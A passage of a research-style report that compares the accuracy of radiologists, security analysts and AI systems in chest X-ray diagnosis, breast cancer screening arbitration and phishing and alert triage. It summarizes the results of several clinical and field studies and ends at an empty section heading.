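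Most of the cases assigned to radiologists with AI concerned the heart or central chest, where splitting the cases scored no better than using the AI alone. For airspace opacity, where using radiologists raised the score by almost 10 points, the network mostly assigned cases to radiologists without AI, as in the original study. The reanalysis is therefore weak evidence for showing radiologists the AI's predictions.

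It does give radiologists a much larger role in airspace opacity, where the AI alone decided only 4 of the 65 cases. One possible reason is that Gao and colleagues scored probability estimates, while Agarwal and colleagues penalized wrong decisions. An AI that gives a healthy patient a 30% chance of disease loses 30 points under the first method, but nothing under the second if 30% is too low to trigger follow-up.

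How often the network used radiologists also depended heavily on the penalty for each human reading. When Gao and colleagues set the penalty at 2 points, the network used radiologists in 36 of the 130 cases, compared with none at 10 points.

### How much of the benefit came from context

The benefit from clinical history is the study's main evidence that radiologists hold valuable information the AI lacks. But the benefit is small and depends on how Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy. They repeated the analysis with several other standards. The table's figures are in percentage points, and a negative number means that the information brought radiologists closer to the standard.

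| Standard | Effect of history | Effect of AI predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Panel of five specialists (main result) | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Panel, counting a finding as present above 30% | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Panel's average probability, without a cutoff | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Panel, only cases where its verdict was clear | −0.4 | +0.7 |
| Panel, after rescaling radiologists' estimates | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Other participants who saw the history | −1.4 | +0.8 |
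| Other participants who saw only the X-ray | +0.3 | +1.9 |

The standard errors are 0.3 or 0.4 points, so the effects of history in the fourth, fifth and last rows could easily be due to chance.

The last two rows show the most serious problem. History brought radiologists closer to colleagues who had also read it, but no closer to colleagues who had seen only the X-ray. The panel of specialists had read it too. This result is consistent with history revealing the truth, since a standard based only on X-rays would lack that information, but also with history pushing everyone's opinion in the same direction. For example, a note with a question about pneumonia might make all its readers more likely to see pneumonia, whether or not the patient has it. Distinguishing between these explanations would require an independent check, such as a CT scan of every patient.

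Whether the AI outperformed most radiologists also depends partly on whose opinion counts as correct. When the standard was the other participants' average, the AI did better than only 43% to 48% of radiologists, instead of 78%. That standard may be unfair to the AI, because radiologists may share habits that it lacks.

The size of the gap is also an imperfect measure of diagnostic skill. The panel considered 14.7% of the findings present, so someone who answered "0%" every time would have an average gap of 14.7 points, smaller than the radiologists' average of 22.6 with the X-ray alone. Because very low estimates produce such small gaps, the average can improve when people hedge less, even if they get no better at telling sick patients from healthy ones. Rescaling the estimates reduces this problem, and it also reduced the effect of history to 0.2 points.

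A small benefit from clinical context would fit with *CheXthought* (2026), a much larger collection of chest X-ray readings in which annotators wrote down their reasoning. It compares readings of 25,666 images for which at least one annotator mentioned the clinical context and at least one did not. Readings that mentioned the context were 1.38 percentage points more accurate on average, though they were less accurate for some conditions. The benefit was largest for conditions that the doctor's request often names or strongly implies, such as an enlarged heart in a patient with known heart failure. The annotators chose whether to mention the context, so more careful readers may account for some of the difference.

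Even if patient history improves diagnosis, people may not be needed to use it. CheXpert lacked the history because its developers had trained it only on images. Agarwal and colleagues explain that clinical text is hard to collect for training because US privacy rules require someone to review it manually and remove identifying details. They did this for their 324 patients and cleared the histories for public release, so anyone could now give them to an AI.

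Everything the radiologists knew about these patients was in writing. They worked remotely and could not call the treating doctor or examine the patient, and the study excluded patients with earlier X-rays. The experiment therefore measured only the value of recorded facts and provides no evidence about what a radiologist might learn from a phone call.

### Radiology models that receive the history

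Some newer models already take in this information. Harrison.Rad 1.5, which Harrison.ai described in July 2026, drafts a report from X-rays, earlier scans and clinical history. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) says the company trained it on about 6.5 million imaging studies. The model is not cleared for clinical use.

Mall and colleagues tested the successor to Harrison.Rad 1 on a simulation of an exam that British radiologists take to qualify. The basic version passed 8 of 16 exam papers, and a version that can also consult the developer's other models passed 10. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 passed none, although GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning turned off. The developer built the simulated exam, estimated the pass marks and used a language model to grade the answers. In 2025, outside evaluators judged 65.4% of Harrison.Rad 1's reports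 clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of radiologists' reports.

These scores don't measure how much a patient's history helps, but Mall and colleagues show how the models handled one case with and without that history. The X-ray showed many small tumors that had spread to both lungs. From the image alone, Harrison.Rad 1.5 identified them, while the three general-purpose models suggested pneumonia or a similar infection. Mall and colleagues then added that the patient was receiving chemotherapy for gestational trophoblastic disease, a group of tumors that develop from pregnancy tissue. With that information, Gemini and Claude gave the correct diagnosis, but GPT-5.4 still suggested pneumonia.

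Two models used a written fact the way supporters of human review expect a radiologist to. But the developer selected this single case, and the history made the answer nearly obvious.

In another example, the models compared a patient's current X-ray with an earlier one. Harrison.Rad 1.5 and GPT-5.4 correctly reported that the pneumonia had worsened. Claude missed a large collection of fluid and described two catheters that were not there. Mall and colleagues acknowledge that, in a single pass, their model has more trouble catching subtler changes, such as a fracture that was invisible on the earlier scan.

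Independent tests suggest that models often use clinical text badly. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of general and medical models on chest X-rays, varying the patient's history, the wording of the question, and whether the text matched the image. The text dominated the models' decisions even when the image contained usable evidence, and irrelevant parts of the history also influenced their answers. Concern about this problem led other researchers to build *MC-CXR* (2026), a benchmark for cases where added context disrupts a model's reading.

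The radiologists in the experiment similarly had useful information from a second source and combined it badly. Even when a model has the patient's record, people may be better at judging which parts matter. Restrepo and colleagues recommend safeguards and stress tests before hospitals consider using such models.

*Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026) describes a model trained with clinical context and recordings of where radiologists looked, a design meant to make its reading of the image less dependent on the text. When the researchers removed the context for 3,679 X-rays, the model's internal representation of the images stayed fairly similar. This suggests that the model can handle a missing history, but the comparison didn't measure whether a history makes its diagnoses more accurate.

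People can also easily overestimate how much a model gets from the image. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested AI systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A medical model that received only the text of the questions answered 55.3% correctly, more than two of the systems that also received the X-rays. Four other systems did use the image, but they still gave about half of their originally correct answers when researchers replaced the X-ray with one that had the opposite answer. Where the image was necessary, the best system beat the text-only model by 10.4% in balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity.

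A model whose score rises after it receives the history may therefore be guessing the diagnosis from the doctor's note without combining the note with the X-ray. Researchers could check this by testing the same model with the X-ray alone, the history alone, both together, and the X-ray with another patient's history. They could start with the 324 Stanford cases, because radiologists have already read those with and without the history. But the comparison would need a better standard than the opinion of specialists who had read the same notes.

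## Breast screening: who overrules whom, and who is right

The chest X-ray experiment had to treat other radiologists' opinions as the truth. In breast screening, researchers can use a better standard: biopsies and later cancer records. Screening programs also record who flagged each mammogram and what happened next, so researchers can count how often people overruled the AI and how often they were right.

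### Arbitrating an AI's recalls

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested what happens to an AI's recommendations when people make the final decision. They used mammograms of 45,602 women from two London screening centers. Two people had originally read each mammogram. The study's human arm used both readings, while in the AI arm a Google system replaced the second reader.

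Twenty-two accredited readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases under each center's usual rules. One center arbitrates only disagreements, and the other arbitrates every recall. In the AI arm, each pair looked at the current mammogram and any earlier one, then at the first reader's notes and the boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas. The software did not display a confidence score for each box.

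The study counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months. The original screening had found 352. Another 136 were *interval cancers*, found between screening rounds, usually through symptoms. The remaining 235 were *next-round cancers*, found at the following screening about three years later. If an AI can detect cancers earlier than people do, it should flag some of the interval and next-round cancers. The table gives the sensitivity for each group and the specificity, in percent.

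| | Two people, before arbitration | Two people, after | Person and AI, before arbitration | Person and AI, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at the original screening | 100.0 | 92.6 | 99.1 | 92.3 |
| Interval cancers | 15.4 | 5.9 | 32.4 | 8.8 |
| Next-round cancers | 12.8 | 5.5 | 34.0 | 8.1 |
| Specificity | 91.3 | 96.5 | 88.2 | 96.8 |

The "before" figures count a woman as recalled if either reader flagged her, so in the AI arm they include the first human reader's flags as well as the AI's. On its own, the AI flagged 27% of the interval cancers and 29% of the next-round cancers.

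Arbitration greatly reduced false alarms but also discarded most of the early warnings. In the AI arm, it cut recalls from about 5,800 women to about 1,800. After arbitration, overall sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% with two human readers, a difference that could be due to chance. Replacing the second reader with AI halved the number of initial human readings but increased arbitrations by 53%, and it did not lead to earlier detection.

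A simulation had suggested a much larger benefit. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested the same AI on 115,973 mammograms from five screening services. When they simulated using it as the second reader, cancer detection rose by 17.7%. With real arbitrators, Warren and colleagues found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 7.6, an increase of under 3%. The two studies covered different women, which may explain part of the gap. But the simulated result also depends on assumptions about how people will respond to the AI's flags, and in London they rejected most of them.

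### The 93 cancers that arbitrators dismissed

The arbitrators overruled the AI's recall for 2,400 women, of whom 2,307 did not have cancer and 93 did. They were therefore right in 96% of these cases and prevented about 25 false alarms for each cancer they dismissed. Of the women they recalled in the AI arm, 20% had cancer, compared with 4% of those whose AI recall they overruled, which shows that they could tell more suspicious cases from less suspicious ones.

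The 93 cancers consisted of 13 that the original screening had found, 28 interval cancers and 52 next-round cancers. The AI was correct to recall these women, but often for the wrong reason. Specialists had marked the true location of the cancer for 84 of them:

- For 24 women, the AI marked the cancer and nothing else.
- For 20, it marked the cancer but also marked harmless areas.
- For 4 women with more than one cancer, it marked one and missed another.
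- For 36, it did not mark the cancer at all.

In those last 36 cases, an arbitrator who saw no cancer in the AI's box was correct, but the woman did have cancer. False marks may also have made the correct ones less convincing. The overruled cancers had an average of 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer.

Earlier mammograms also influenced the arbitrators' decisions. The arbitrators had one for 75% of the 93 women, compared with about half of all the women they considered in the AI arm. They said it changed their decision in about two-thirds of the cases where they had one. The AI did not use earlier images, so only the people had this context. Warren and colleagues suggest that arbitrators may have dismissed some of these cancers because they saw no change since the previous mammogram. An unchanged spot is usually harmless, but a slow-growing cancer can also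 look unchanged.

The earlier images probably also helped the arbitrators dismiss many of the 2,307 false alarms, so this does not show that the images made arbitration worse. The arbitrators said the earlier mammogram changed their decision in 60% of all AI-arm cases that had one, nearly as often as for the overruled cancers. To measure the net effect, researchers would need to have the same cases arbitrated with and without the earlier images, as Agarwal and colleagues did with clinical histories.

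The arbitrators probably could reasonably have recalled 13 of these 93 women, because the original readers did. It is less clear for the other 80, since many interval cancers leave no visible sign on the previous mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found no abnormality in 69%. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (2026), radiologists reviewed 46 interval cancers from screening with tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image of the breast. They judged that readers had clearly missed 8 and that another 10 had shown small but significant signs.

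Reviewers in such studies typically know that the woman had cancer, which makes faint signs easier to see. The London arbitrators didn't know, and 93% of the cases they considered were harmless. But the 93 cancers are not typical, because the AI had flagged all of them, and it may be able to use signs that people cannot see. The best candidates for earlier detection are the 24 cancers that the AI marked without any false marks. Including these, the AI marked at least one cancer in 48 women, about half of the 93.

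Better information about the AI's marks might have saved some of these. The arbitrators saw no confidence scores, so a box that had barely passed the AI's threshold looked the same as one it had scored as almost certainly cancer. Warren and colleagues suggest showing a score for each box, giving the AI earlier images, and telling readers afterwards which women had cancer.

### Flags from colleagues and flags from AI

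Human readers also raise many false alarms, and the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD allows a comparison of how arbitrators treat false alarms from humans and from AI. Two radiologists and an AI independently read the mammograms of 54,991 women, and any flag sent the case to a consensus discussion. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) reports how often each outcome followed each combination of flags.

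| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 recalls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34 |

The consensus group was three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one radiologist as a woman flagged only by the AI. But recalls after AI-only flags were over six times as likely to find cancer. If the group had recalled AI-only cases at the same 14.2% rate as cases flagged by one radiologist, it would have recalled 268 of these women instead of 86. Even if none of the extra women had cancer, the AI-only recalls would still have found twice as many cancers per woman recalled as those based on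 one radiologist's flag.

A high yield among the 86 recalled women might just mean that the radiologists chose well whom to recall, not that they distrusted the AI and missed cancers as a result. According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, Dembrower and colleagues acknowledge that mammograms flagged only by the AI may contain less obvious signs, which could explain the lower recall rate without distrust. They plan to check how many of the dismissed women later developed interval cancers.

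Flags that radiologists raised without the AI's agreement led to 623 recalls, almost half of the total, but these recalls found only 18 of the 235 cancers. Flags that the AI raised without either radiologist led to 86 recalls, which found 19 cancers. Radiologists and the AI therefore each found about the same number of cancers that the other had missed, but the radiologists' flags required about seven times as many recalls.

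In Aberdeen, experienced readers also found cancers by reviewing AI flags. de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, studied 10,889 women and revealed the AI's output only when it recommended a recall and the normal human process had decided against one, which happened 1,345 times. Panels of two or three senior readers recalled 55 of these women and found 11 cancers, in addition to the 106 that routine screening had found. Four of the 11 women had already been through arbitration, so in their cases the AI's flag led people to reverse a decision that others had considered carefully.

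The senior readers spent less than 30 seconds on most cases. They most often dismissed a flag because the mammogram showed no notable change from earlier images, the reason given in 54% of cases. This saved many women from unnecessary tests, but it may also have led readers to dismiss some cancers, as it may have in London. De Vries and colleagues do not yet have the three years of follow-up needed to find out.

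### Overrides in both directions

German data show what happens when radiologists accept an AI's warning and when they overrule its judgment that a mammogram is normal. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites in a project called PRAIM. The AI tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal and applied a "safety net" to the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist judged one of these unsuspicious, the software displayed a warning, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The warning appeared only after the radiologist had given an answer, so the software recorded what they would have decided without it.

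Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or 38 cancers per 100 recalls. Radiologists also found 8,032 mammograms suspicious that the AI had tagged as normal, and these went to a consensus conference. They led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses, or about 1 per 100 recalls.

The comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because the AI issued warnings only about mammograms it rated highly suspicious, whereas radiologists who rejected a normal tag were looking for cancer where it was rarest. People also contributed to the warnings' high yield, since a radiologist had to accept each warning and a consensus conference had to agree before the woman was recalled. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 warnings that radiologists rejected were for mammograms of women with cancer. Eisemann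 and colleagues say that the 204 cancers would have been missed without the warnings, but a second radiologist also read each mammogram and might have caught some of them.

Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each mammogram, so the AI and control groups were not randomized. They could see the normal tag in their worklist before choosing. Some used the AI software to read all the mammograms tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious images. As a result, 59.4% of mammograms in the AI group were tagged normal, compared with 53.3% in the control group, so cancer was likely to be more common in the control group.

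To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues gave the most weight to cases that had a similar chance of being in either group, given the AI's tag and the radiologists who read them. After this adjustment, the AI group had 6.7 cancer diagnoses per 1,000 women and the control group had 5.7, with similar recall rates. The result held up in several checks, but no adjustment can rule out that radiologists chose the software for reasons the data did not capture.

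Seeing a normal tag may also have made radiologists less likely to spot cancers the AI had missed. Radiologists in the control group found 25 cancers among 107,164 mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. In the AI group, they found 20 among 154,891, or 1.3 per 10,000. The numbers are small, however, and chance or the way radiologists chose their software could also explain the difference.

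### The randomized trial

In Sweden, the MASAI trial avoided this selection problem by randomly assigning 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI-supported group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the AI marked suspicious areas on mammograms scored 8 or higher.

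Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This 12% reduction could be due to chance, but the trial established that AI-supported screening was not substantially worse by this measure.

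The rise in sensitivity came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. The published rates imply that screening found roughly 75 more cancers in the AI group, which had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. Longer follow-up could help distinguish between the two.

MASAI is strong evidence that radiologists with this AI can do better than two radiologists without it. But it can't show what the radiologists added to the AI, because people made every recall decision in both groups. The radiologists may have corrected many of the AI's mistakes, or dismissed cancers it had found, as the arbitrators in London did. The AI also determined how many people read each mammogram, rated how suspicious it was and marked where to look, so the improvement can't be attributed to any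 one of these changes. A future trial could separate the human contribution by also recording the AI's own recall decision and the radiologist's unaided one for every woman.

### Letting AI close low-risk cases

The case for human review is weakest for mammograms that the AI considers very unlikely to show cancer. In the PRAIM study's AI group, reading every mammogram tagged normal once, at the measured average of 39 seconds, would take about 1,700 hours, or 84 hours for each of the 20 cancers that radiologists found among them. This excludes the second reader's time and the recall of 1,885 women who did not have cancer.

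Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the AI had closed all these cases without human review. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% when radiologists read everything. The recall rate would have been 15.0% lower than in the control group, and radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer mammograms to read.

Much larger Norwegian data support the same conclusion. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (2025) examined the 70% of mammograms that a commercial AI considered least suspicious. These mammograms included only 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, or about one in every 6,650 mammograms. They also included 625 of the 1,812 interval cancers, but radiologists had not detected those either, so human reading had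 not helped these women.

The number of cancers missed depends heavily on the AI. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, ran a similar simulation on 114,229 mammograms using Mirai, an open-source model that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer. If Mirai closed 75% of the cases, the program would miss 141 of the 716 cancers that radiologists had caught, or 20%, compared with 1.8% in the Norwegian data. If it closed only 36%, the program would miss 30. The populations and procedures also differed, and radiologists sometimes had three-dimensional images that Mirai couldn't use. But the contrast shows why a threshold that is safe for one system may not be safe for another.

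Radiologists with fewer cases to read might also find more of the cancers in them. Bernstein and colleagues estimate that closing 36% of cases would cause no net loss if radiologists caught 30% of the cancers they would otherwise have missed in the rest, though the 30% is purely illustrative.

A prospective Spanish study led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot tested this kind of workflow. Radiologists read only about a third of the mammograms, as Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, while radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% (Institut national du cancer, 2026). Closing a case without a radiologist reading it cannot detect a cancer, so the improvement must have come from the mammograms that radiologists still read. However, the recall rate also rose by 14.8%, which means more women were sent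 for further tests.

Another approach is to let the AI decide only when it is confident, whether or not it recommends a recall. Sarah Verboom and colleagues tested this on Dutch mammograms, as Allegretto describes in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. Radiologists read 61.9% of the examinations, and the recall and cancer detection rates stayed about the same. The AI was much better at distinguishing cancers from harmless cases when it was confident (an AUC of 0.96) than when it was uncertain (0.87). Radiologists also made more mistakes on the uncertain cases, so they were reading the examinations on which both they and the AI were least reliable.

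As AI improves, the number of cancers that only radiologists catch seems to fall faster than the number that radiologists and AI both miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared two versions of one commercial system. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%, so the share outside the highest-risk group fell by half. Both versions gave the highest score to about 45% of interval cancers.

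Even a program that lets AI close most cases would need people to read some mammograms. The AI systems in London and Aberdeen could not process about a tenth of examinations, for example because the woman had breast implants or the number of images was unusual. People would also need to watch for changes in the AI's performance. Kelly and colleagues ran the Google system at 12 screening sites and found that the new mammograms differed enough from earlier ones to require a new threshold. Updates to X-ray machines can cause similar problems. If nobody reads the mammograms that an AI closes, a program may not discover such a problem until women return with symptoms. Reading a random sample could reveal it sooner, but the sample would have to be large because cancer is so rare among these cases.

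## Security alert triage: field studies and tests of AI analysts

Security centers often never learn whether they closed an alert correctly, whereas breast screening programs eventually learn which women had cancer. Few studies of AI in security centers therefore measure accuracy, and most measure how analysts use the AI and how fast they work. But the field studies identify knowledge that analysts have and the AI lacks.

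### One alert from detection to closure

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts, mostly students, handle alerts at a large university's security center. One recurring alert comes from a detection rule that triggers when a device on the campus network contacts a tunnel service, which makes a program on someone's own computer reachable from the internet.

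The analyst looks up the outside address on services that track malicious ones, then searches the logs for the campus address that contacted it. Because the network lends addresses to devices temporarily, the analyst checks another system to find which device had that address at the time, then a registration portal to find the device's owner. Up to this point, the work is mostly copying a value from one system into the next, which an AI can do if it has access to those systems.

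The analyst must then decide whether the activity is legitimate. Students at this university run their own devices, and it is normal for them to set up tunnels, so the analyst will usually write a short report and close the alert. The analyst couldn't tell from the logs alone how normal this is. The same traffic from a hospital's records server would deserve a closer look.

Other alerts depend on other facts from outside the logs.

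| What the analyst needs to know | Where an AI might read it | What might be missing there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the IT department planned a server change | Change calendar or maintenance ticket | An urgent change that nobody logged |
| Whether an employee is traveling | Travel booking or work calendar | A private trip |
| How important a machine is | Asset list | A new use since the last update |
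| Who was using a device | Device registration | Someone who borrowed it |
| Whether the activity is normal here | Closed tickets for similar alerts | The analysts' reasons for closing them |
| Whether the person did it deliberately | Usually nowhere | The answer, until someone asks |

Some of this context is *unconnected*, meaning it is in a system the AI can't read. The rest is *unrecorded*, meaning nobody has written it down. Extra tools could supply unconnected context such as account roles, the purpose of each machine, approved maintenance and change records, according to *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. To get unrecorded context, somebody has to write down what they know or ask the person involved. An AI could also ask, so the human advantage may be limited to knowing whom to ask and whether to believe the answer. Authority to disconnect the device is a separate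 matter.

### An AI assistant inside the center

Two of the researchers worked as analysts at the university's center during the 14-month study and built an AI assistant, the Companion, based on the routine they had learned. It looks up the evidence and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It ran on fairly small language models on the center's own hardware to keep data inside the university. Analysts with at least six months' experience could use it during the last four months of the study, and Banstola and colleagues examined 108 tickets from six of these analysts.

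The analysts used at least part of the Companion's text in 98 of the 108 closing reports, but they kept its verdict in only 72. Readers can use the published counts to work out how each kind of verdict changed.

| Companion's draft verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst left uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benign (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
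| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts changed 36 verdicts, 34 of them to less suspicious ones. They mostly used local knowledge to dismiss alerts, much as the arbitrators in London used earlier mammograms. Fifteen of the 26 uncertain tickets they closed as benign were tunnel alerts, which the Companion had to assess without information on how common tunnels were on campus.

Nobody had recorded that knowledge when the study began, but 15 closed tickets now contain at least the outcome. An AI that could search old tickets might learn from them, as Chen and colleagues' system learned from 100 past decisions. But it would learn what analysts usually do, which may be wrong. If one of the 15 tunnels was hostile, the AI would learn to repeat the analysts' mistake.

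Banstola and colleagues found only one clear AI error among the seven cases where the Companion called an alert malicious and the analyst called it benign. The alert cited a malware sample as background, and the Companion treated it as if it had been on the computer. The other six were judgment calls. In four of them, the analysts closed the tickets because the firewall had already blocked the traffic. This looks more like a disagreement about what "malicious" should mean than about the facts, and the center could settle it with a written rule.

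In 12 tickets, analysts added details about a device, its user or the traffic because the Companion's searches had found nothing. Since the analysts found these details, most were probably in a system the Companion couldn't reach or had searched badly. Analysts rarely shared what they knew with the Companion. They gave it extra context in three tickets and extra data in four.

The study can't show whether the analysts' changes were improvements, because nobody independently checked the verdicts. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the Companion and read its draft before deciding, so there is no record of what they would have concluded alone. They agreed with all 38 of the Companion's benign verdicts, so either it was right every time or they accepted its mistakes. Any missed attacks would be among these tickets.

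Analysts were slow to trust the Companion, however. In the first four weeks they used it for only three tickets, partly because it reported its search results as text, which a language model could have made up. The researchers then had it attach screenshots of the original pages. In the last four weeks, analysts used it for 48% of the center's tickets. In one case it did invent a suspicious web domain, which the analyst discovered by asking where the domain had come from. The three most frequent users estimated that it saved them roughly 30% to 50% of their time, but the center had not measured how long tickets took before they had the Companion.

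### What analysts ask AI to do

A larger field study suggests that analysts prefer to make the final decision themselves. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months. The analysts worked for the security company eSentire in Ireland and Canada, according to SC Magazine UK's *LLM Research Determines Usability in SOCs*. About 31% of the queries were about understanding or writing computer commands, and 22% were about writing and editing text. Only 4% asked for a direct answer, such as whether something was malicious, according to CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study*.

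CSIRO, the Australian science agency that ran the study, takes this as a sign that AI is valuable for supporting analysts' decisions rather than replacing them. But the queries only show how analysts chose to use a chatbot, and a chatbot without access to the company's logs may not have enough information to judge an alert. The study didn't compare the accuracy of the analysts' own judgments with GPT-4's.

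Banstola and colleagues also cite *Integrating large language models into security incident response* (Kramer and colleagues, 2025), a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. Summaries the AI wrote alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. Summaries that analysts and the AI wrote together could take less effort and be more readable and consistent. This is evidence that people can improve an AI's incident summaries, though writing a summary is a different task from deciding whether an alert is real.

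Other studies record opinions. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 892 posts about these tools from three security forums on Reddit. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) reports that, across earlier research, practitioners consistently see AI as an aid rather than an autonomous analyst. These attitudes affect which tools security centers adopt, but they are not evidence of whether humans or AI make fewer mistakes.

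### Microsoft's studies of its own products

Microsoft sells AI tools for security teams, and its researchers have tested them in live use and in a controlled trial. The live study, *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024), compared 89 organizations that had adopted Microsoft's Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that had not. The data covered 95,522 incidents over six months in 2024.

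Organizations with Copilot resolved incidents about 30% faster relative to the comparison group from the third month after adoption, with no clear difference in the first two months. The later result only just reached statistical significance, and organizations that bought Copilot may also have hired more staff or improved training. The study left out incidents that took more than 12 hours, which may be where an analyst's knowledge matters most. It also didn't measure whether analysts resolved incidents correctly, so closing a real attack too quickly would count as an improvement.

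The controlled trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), did measure accuracy. It tested a Microsoft AI that sorts suspicious emails reported by employees. The analysis covers 167 security analysts from outside the company, each of whom judged 25 emails. One group saw the AI's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it classified as malicious at the front of the queue. Another group received the emails in the same order but didn't know an AI was involved. A control group received them in random order.

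The emails came from a set of 93 real reports, 11 of them malicious. The AI had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono changed some of its verdicts and gave them plausible explanations to study how analysts respond to mistakes. Each analyst's queue included one malicious email that the AI appeared to have missed and one harmless email that it appeared to have flagged. The table shows the percentage of correct judgments.

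| Email | With the AI's verdict | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious, AI right | 88 | 82 |
| Malicious, AI wrong | 54 | 83 |
| Harmless, AI right | 86 | 65 |
| Harmless, AI wrong | 46 | 52 |

When the AI wrongly called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw its verdict were much more likely to miss the threat. Bono says that analysts did not simply accept the AI's *malicious* verdicts, because the differences in the first and last rows could be due to chance. But each analyst saw only one wrongly flagged email, too few to rule out a sizable effect.

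The control group's 83% also probably overstates how often analysts would catch the AI's real misses. Bono created these misses by relabeling malicious emails that the AI had detected, so they were no harder to spot than the others. Emails that fool an AI may also be more likely to fool people.

The product normally closes emails that it classifies as harmless and sends only the rest to analysts. Bono estimates that with this arrangement, analysts find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, mostly because they don't have to read the closed emails.

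Bono compares this arrangement with analysts working alone, but the results also allow a comparison with the AI alone. On the original 93 emails, the AI made no mistakes, so human review could only make its results worse, and analysts rejected 12% of its correct warnings. In larger samples, Microsoft found that about 80% of the AI's warnings were correct and that it caught about 80% of malicious emails. At those rates, for every 100 malicious emails, the AI would catch about 80 and raise about 20 false alarms. If analysts reviewed these 100 warnings and made errors at the same rates as in the trial, they would remove about 9 false alarms but also dismiss about 10 malicious emails. The trial gave analysts four points for recognizing a malicious email and one for recognizing a harmless one, because missing an attack does much more harm. Under that scoring, their review would make the results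 worse overall.

However, the analysts in the trial had little chance to use local knowledge. They were outsiders who judged emails to Microsoft employees using only screenshots and files. A Microsoft analyst might recognize a supplier's name or ask the recipient whether they were expecting an invoice. The trial therefore measured how well people recheck evidence that the AI has already examined, the kind of review where they have the least to add.

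Bono concludes that reviewing the emails the AI closes has little benefit, because analysts who see its verdict usually agree with it. Hiding the verdict would make their review more independent but also produce more false alarms. If employees reported 1,000 emails, 118 of them malicious (about the same proportion as in the original set), the AI would close about 24 malicious emails and 858 harmless ones. At the trial's rates, analysts who saw the verdicts would recover about 13 of the 24 and raise 120 false alarms, while those who didn't would recover about 20 and raise 300. A center could instead hide the verdicts for a small random sample, which would at least let it estimate how many attacks the AI is missing.

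### AI agents that search for evidence

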